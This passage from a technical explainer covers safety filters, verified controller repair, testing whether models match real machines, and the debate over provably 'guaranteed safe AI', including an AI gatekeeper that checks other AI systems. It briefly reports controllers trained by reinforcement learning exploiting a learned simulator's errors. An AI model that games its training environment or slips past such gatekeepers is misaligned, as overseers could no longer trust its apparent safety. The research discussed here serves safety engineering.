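where h′ is the rate of change of h and a is a positive number chosen by the designer. The system can therefore approach the edge, but more and more slowly. Of the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the main controller wanted.

Consider a point at position x that moves at rate u and must stay below 1. With h = 1 − x, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(1 − x).

If a is 2 per second, the point may move forward at up to 2 units per second at x = 0, but only 0.2 at x = 0.9. The filter leaves any slower movement unchanged. If the filter updates continuously, a point that starts below x = 1 never reaches it.

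A digital filter holds each action for a control period of T seconds. If the main controller always pushes forward as fast as the filter allows, the remaining distance changes as follows:

1 − x_(k+1) = (1 − aT)(1 − x_k).

The point therefore never passes 1 if aT is at most 1, and passes it in the first period if aT is larger:

| Periods | Position, aT = 0.5 | Position, aT = 1 | Position, aT = 1.5 |
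|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.125 |

A filter that is safe in theory can be unsafe on a slow computer. With ten updates per second, a can be at most 10. If each action also takes effect one period late, the point behaves like the delayed water tank, and aT can be at most 1/4 for a point that starts at rest.

The last column may also help explain a disagreement about chattering. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters of this kind eliminate it, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists it as one of the filters' problems. The continuous filter is smooth, but with aT = 1.5 the point jumps back and forth across the limit.

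A vehicle that controls its acceleration needs a different function. Hobbs and colleagues use h = 2d − v², where d is the distance from the wall and v is the speed. This is positive when the vehicle can still stop before the wall by braking at 1 metre per second squared. Using d alone would place no limit on the acceleration, because the rate at which d changes depends only on the current speed. At 1 metre from the wall and a speed of 1 metre per second, with a = 1, the filter already requires braking at half strength, while the Simplex switch would still allow full acceleration. The filter therefore intervenes earlier but more gently, and increasing a brings it closer to the abrupt switch.

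This approach doesn't need a backup controller, but someone has to find a function h for which a permitted action always exists within the limits of the motors and brakes. Finding one can be as hard as finding a safe region for a Simplex switch.

### Repairing a controller with ReachECO

Monitors and filters must run for as long as the system operates. Kresse and colleagues instead propose repairing the controller in advance with a method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one fixed action to each. Such controllers can be trained as digital circuits, and Kresse and colleagues report that their quality is comparable to that of ordinary neural networks.

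ReachECO alternates between forward and backward analysis:

1. It computes the reachable set step by step, as an ordinary verifier does, until part of the set might enter an unsafe or lost state.
2. For that part, it looks for a different action that avoids the danger.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one control period and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two periods, then goes back further if necessary. It records any states it has proved to be lost.
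4. It combines the solutions for all the failures it has found. Two of them may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies them all, preferably close to the original. If there is none, the search goes back further.
5. It changes the controller in those cells and resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

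The repair adds a small circuit that corrects the action in the chosen cells and leaves the controller's output unchanged everywhere else. Retraining, by contrast, can change the controller's behavior anywhere and introduce new failures.

If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, that controller is provably safe in the model for the number of steps analyzed, and for all time if the reachable set stops growing. The method always finishes, but it may return "unknown". It is certain to find a repair only if one exists among the actions it tries, the approximations are tight enough to prove that repair safe, and the solver has enough time.

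Kresse and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks. In the first, a car approaches another car that drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time, from starting states that cover about 96 percent of the safe region considered. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so safety did not come at the expense of performance here. The table compares the repairs with other methods:

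| Method | Given the lost states? | Proved safe | Time | Share of behavior changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 seconds | 8% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 seconds | 13% |
| Retraining the same controllers | Yes | Yes | 25 seconds | 97% |
| Retraining ordinary networks | Yes | Yes | 29 minutes | 48% |
| Further training towards the requirement | No | No | 47 seconds | 41% |

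The last two rows started from a different type of network, so the comparison isn't exact.

The second benchmark is a version of the spacecraft-docking problem that the competition tools could not settle. ReachECO proved three controllers safe until docking, in 15 to 65 minutes each, from a larger starting region than the competition's. One needed no changes and one needed changes in five cells. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of simulations from the starting region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. But these were the team's own controllers, so the competition's network has still not been proved safe.

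In the third benchmark, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier found a possible failure after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated cars almost never entered some of the changed cells. The danger there may have been real but rare, or only a result of the approximation.

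The search takes longer when the intervention has to come many steps before the failure. In a smaller version of the first benchmark, the repair took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO kept no record of lost states, 29 seconds when it recorded them during the search, and 3 seconds when it had them from the start. All three benchmarks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

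The repaired controller needs no backup or monitor for the failures the proof covers. But the proof in the first benchmark assumes that the car ahead never brakes, so a driver relying on this controller in real traffic would still need protection against a sudden stop.

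## How far does a guarantee about a model hold for the real system?

Every guarantee about a closed loop depends on assumptions, such as the one that the car ahead never brakes, and Li and colleagues express the dependence as a formula:

(the model meets its requirement) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system meets its requirement).

Proof tools can establish the first condition, but the second concerns a particular machine in particular surroundings, so further computation on the model cannot settle it. If rain halves a car's grip, the braking proof still holds for the model but no longer applies to the car.

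### What researchers assume

Li and colleagues collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They left out papers without an obvious guarantee and papers whose contribution resembled one they already had. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, then labeled each assumption by subject. An assumption can have several labels, so the table gives shares of all 637 labels:

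| Class | What the assumptions concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | How the model simplifies the system, how faithful it is, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, trusted tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physics, actuator limits, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

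Sensing and perception account for the smallest share of explicit assumptions, although false readings or unstable classifications were central to the 737 MAX, Qantas and Tempe accidents. Li and colleagues suspect that many papers assume accurate sensing without saying so. They also found few explicit assumptions about neural networks.

A useful assumption is one that engineers can test. One paper in the survey assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, which anyone can check by counting the gaps in recorded data. Li and colleagues excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could refute them.

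The survey counts assumptions in papers but doesn't measure how often anyone tests them on a machine. Some gaps may also come from page limits or the choice of papers, since the survey left out research on real-time scheduling. But a second survey, *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), also suggests that few researchers study the step from model to machine. It found that only 16 of 186 papers addressed whether results from design or simulation remain valid after deployment.

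### Adding a bounded disturbance

One way to narrow the gap is to prove more than the model strictly needs. Engineers add an unknown term w to the plant's equation,

x′ = f(x, u) + w, with w between −W and W,

and prove the requirement for every possible w. The proof then covers any machine whose motion differs from f by at most W, whether the difference comes from friction, wind or wear.

In the water tank with continuous feedback and a gain of 0.5, for example, a disturbance of up to W can hold the level at most W/0.5, or 2W, from its target. If the level must stay within 1.5 centimetres of its target, the design tolerates a model error of up to 0.75 centimetres per second. Engineers can compare this limit with measurements.

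A larger W makes the system more cautious, just as weaker backup brakes force a car to intervene earlier. It can also make the proof take longer. Allowing for errors in the actions of one cruise-control network raised the proof time from two minutes to nine.

The method suits errors that stay small, such as a slightly inaccurate braking rate. It doesn't work for a pedestrian missing from the model, because a W large enough to cover that omission would make any proof impossible.

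### Testing whether the model fits the machine

Conformance testing is one way to find the bound W. Engineers give the model and the machine the same inputs and compare the resulting trajectories. Houssam Abbas, Georgios Fainekos and colleagues call two trajectories close if every point on one has a counterpart on the other within a time τ and a distance ε. If the two trajectories are close and the model's speed always stays below 120 − ε, the machine's speed stays below 120.

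Another version, reachset conformance, requires every measured trajectory to lie inside the model's reachable set. If one falls outside, engineers can enlarge W until it fits. Suppose they do this for 99 test runs and keep the largest W that any run needed. If the next run comes from the same source, the chance that it needs a larger W is at most 1 in 100, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. This bound doesn't apply to driving on ice if all 99 runs were on dry roads.

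In 2020, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues trained a dozen neural networks to steer a small racing car from laser measurements, then compared the verification results with how the real car drove. The verification tools of the time could handle only about 40 of the 1,081 laser rays in a typical scan. In surroundings similar to the model, the verification results correlated strongly with safe driving on the real car. In other surroundings, faulty laser readings could make the car behave differently from the model.

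### ModelPlex: checking the model while the system runs

Conformance tests end before the system goes into service, but brakes wear and roads get wet afterwards. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, therefore derives checks that run during operation. One compares the controller's actions with the condition that Teuber and colleagues verified in advance for their networks. Another tests whether the plant's measured change since the last sample could have come from the model's equations. ModelPlex also proves that the model's safety proof covers every run that passes these checks.

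For a car that brakes at rate b for t seconds, the second check follows from the equations of motion:

new speed = v − bt,
new distance = d − vt + bt²/2.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from an obstacle, and in the model it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. After half a second of braking, its speed should be 17.5 metres per second. On a wet road where it brakes at only 3, its speed is 18.5, and the check fails.

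This alarm comes too late, because at the lower braking rate the car needs another 57 metres to stop and has about 50. It hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. The check correctly detects that the proof no longer applies, but the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing. Avoiding the collision would have required the original proof to allow for weaker brakes.

A check that the real system matches its model can't demand exact equality, because measurements are noisy and no car brakes at exactly the modeled rate. The model needs to allow a range of braking rates, which conformance tests can help engineers choose. In 2019, Bohrer, Mitsch, Platzer and colleagues tested such checks on simulated ground robots that drive from waypoint to waypoint. The model's assumptions held in the simulations, but the team found a trade-off between a robot's compliance with the model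 and its performance.

Runtime checks have also worked on physical hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers had injected. In the physical tests, hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

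*When World Models Lie* (2026) applies a related idea to a learned model of a robot that has to throw a tomato from a pan into a trash can. The method compares the model's predictions with what happens and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. In 480 runs, all the methods prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the robot received outdated observations, a method that detects unfamiliar situations responded too weakly, probably because the model's wrong predictions still looked familiar. The error-based method still prevented most failures. Unlike ModelPlex, it has no supporting proof, and its error threshold comes from only 30 runs.

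### Do simulated failures recur on real hardware?

A simulator can be wrong in two ways: it can show failures that the real machine wouldn't have, or miss failures that it would. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured both on a small rover that a neural network steers from camera images. An algorithm searched for patches of image noise that would disturb the steering. The team then compared two simulated runs for each of 60 noise patterns with the real rover's result:

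| | Rover left the track | Rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator showed a failure | 58 | 3 |
| Simulator showed no failure | 28 | 31 |

When the simulator showed a failure, the rover also failed in 95 percent of cases. The patterns were chosen to cause trouble and the rover failed in 72 percent of all cases, so the 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The cases where the simulator showed no failure matter more for safety, and in almost half of them the rover still left the track.

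Some of these misses may be due to differences between the tracks. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns that left less room to recover. The experiment therefore shows that passing in simulation was poor evidence of how this rover would perform on this real track, but it doesn't show how much of the difference a better simulator would remove.

Other simulators are too pessimistic. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a dish-stacking task in which two learned controllers succeeded in every real attempt but in only 34 and 64 percent of simulated attempts. The simulator still ranked the controllers almost correctly, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92 for real and simulated success rates on this task and two others. This evidence is limited because each task had only three controllers. Such a simulator may help engineers choose between controllers,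 but its failure rate can't be used as an estimate of the real one.

Learned world models have a more worrying tendency to miss failures. They let a controller run in closed loop without a robot or a hand-built simulator. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested one with four versions of RT-1, a robot controller from Google, on opening and closing drawers:

| Controller version | Success in the world model | Success on the robot |
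|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 13.9% | 0% |
| RT-1-X | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| 15 percent of training | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| Fully trained | 69.4% | 87.1% |

The ranking is right, and the average error of 15.1 percentage points was the lowest of the five world models tested. But the untrained controller, which never succeeded on the robot, succeeded in about one in seven generated runs. The real results come from separate trials, so individual failures can't be compared.

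*WALL-SS* (2026) paired each of 600 runs in a world model with a run on a real robot. The world model overestimated progress most when the robot had to insert one object into another. Such steps depend on contact forces, which are hard to see in a camera image.

A world model can predict success rates well and still be wrong about how a controller fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models, mostly against a conventional simulator. In one case, a controller's success rate at adjusting a bottle fell from 100 percent to zero when they turned the bottle by another 20 degrees. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95 percent of the predictions understated the change.

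They also compared six of the models with 400 runs on a real humanoid robot. The predicted frequencies of planning and execution errors were off by 9 to 24 percentage points on average. Some of this difference may be chance, since repeated runs in one conventional simulator differed by about 6 points, and the team did not repeat the real runs.

Training a controller inside a world model can make the errors worse. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt learned simulators of a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded data rows, none of which contained a fall. Controllers trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside them, but in all 80 episodes outside them. Reinforcement learning had exploited situations where the simulators' errors made the controllers look better than they were.

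Adding failures to the training data can reduce a model's optimism, but it can also make the model too pessimistic. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a model that became less optimistic about the failures it was trained on, but also more pessimistic about actions that succeed. Tests should therefore include successful actions as well as failures, because a model that always predicts failure would pass a test made up only of failures.

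How closely a simulator must match reality depends on what is being tested. Developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, said a simulator could be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. Real-world checks often come late. *ROBOGATE* (2026) maps the conditions under which robot controllers fail in simulation, but leaves a 500-run check on a real arm to future work.

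### What aviation and road regulators accept

Regulators rarely require a mathematical proof about the closed loop. The main texts differ in whether they ask for evidence about the software, the learned component or the whole vehicle:

| Text | Status | Evidence about the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, aircraft software | Accepted way to meet aviation rules | Not its main subject; other processes cover the aircraft |
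| DO-333, its formal-methods supplement | Accepted alongside DO-178C | Not required; says when a proof can replace reviews or tests |
| EASA's machine learning guidance | Guidance | Partly, when the component is integrated into the system |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | Voluntary standard | Yes, at the level of the vehicle |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Binding for approval in countries that apply it | Yes, including track and road tests |

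DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements. Developers must trace code to requirements and test it, with stricter rules for software whose failure would be more serious. The standard lists faulty feedback loops among the errors that tests on the target hardware typically reveal, but the system-level safety process addresses whether the requirements themselves keep the aircraft safe. Software can correctly implement a flawed rule, as it did with the 1.2-second hold on Qantas flight 72.

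Under DO-333, a proof can replace some of these tests if the method is sound and the developer justifies its assumptions. The developer still has to run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about source code can't show that the hardware runs the code as expected.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people. For these systems, EASA asks for evidence about the training data, performance on new data and stability when inputs change slightly. The guidance does not cover reinforcement learning, which is used to train many of the controllers that researchers verify in closed loop. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

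ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a perception system misjudges a pedestrian. Developers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, test known hazardous scenarios, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They can combine analysis, simulation and test driving, so a proof may contribute but isn't required.

UN Regulation 157 contains a closed-loop requirement in numbers. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

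v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The other car must also keep its speed and have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 20 metres per second, the limit is about 2 seconds, or 40 metres. Multiplying the formula by v gives v²/12 + 0.35v, which is the distance needed to brake at 6 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. It is a braking rule like the one in the KeYmaera X proof, but approval rests on tests and audits instead of a proof.

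The regulation also requires manufacturers who use simulated tests as evidence to show that their simulation tools are credible, including by comparing simulated results with physical tests. This comparison is a form of conformance testing, and the rover results show why it is needed.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from cars and aircraft to advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

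ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around a similar idea. It planned to develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, use AI to help produce them, and test the approach in areas such as energy and transport. An AI "gatekeeper" would check what other AI systems are about to do.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a guarantee about a model may not hold for the real system, because proofs are about symbols and models of the physical world are at best approximations. To prove that an engineered virus is harmless, for example, one would need a model of the human body and detailed data about its state, which nobody has. He doubts that more capable AI will soon fill this gap. He also notes that even after proving something about a physical device, people would have to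 keep inspecting the device, because someone could have altered it.

Both sides accept that a proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions hold there. They disagree first about how accurate a world model has to be. Supporters say it is enough for the range of behavior the model allows to include what really happens, as with a plant equation that has a bounded disturbance. Dickson objects that for the most dangerous uses of AI, nobody knows how large the disturbance is. A bound wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful action.

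People also disagree about whether an AI's effects can be confined to something they can model. An AI that only adjusts power plants has a limited set of actions, and the physics of the plants is known. Even there, the model could be wrong about details such as the protection settings in the Iberian blackout. There are no comparable equations for the effects of an AI that talks to millions of people.

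They also differ on how much AI can help. Finding proofs is becoming easier, as GPT-5's success with KeYmaera X showed, so the effort proofs require is a weaker objection than in 2024. But Dickson's main objection concerns the model, which easier proofs don't address. The legged-robot study gives his side some support, since a controller optimized against a learned model exploited the model's errors. However, that model was trained to predict typical behavior, not to include everything that might happen, so its failure doesn't show that a model with that coverage is impossible.

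Finally, when an assumption fails, a runtime check can stop a robot, and stopping is often safe. But the check offers little protection if the harm is already irreversible by the time it detects the failure, as it would be after the release of a virus.
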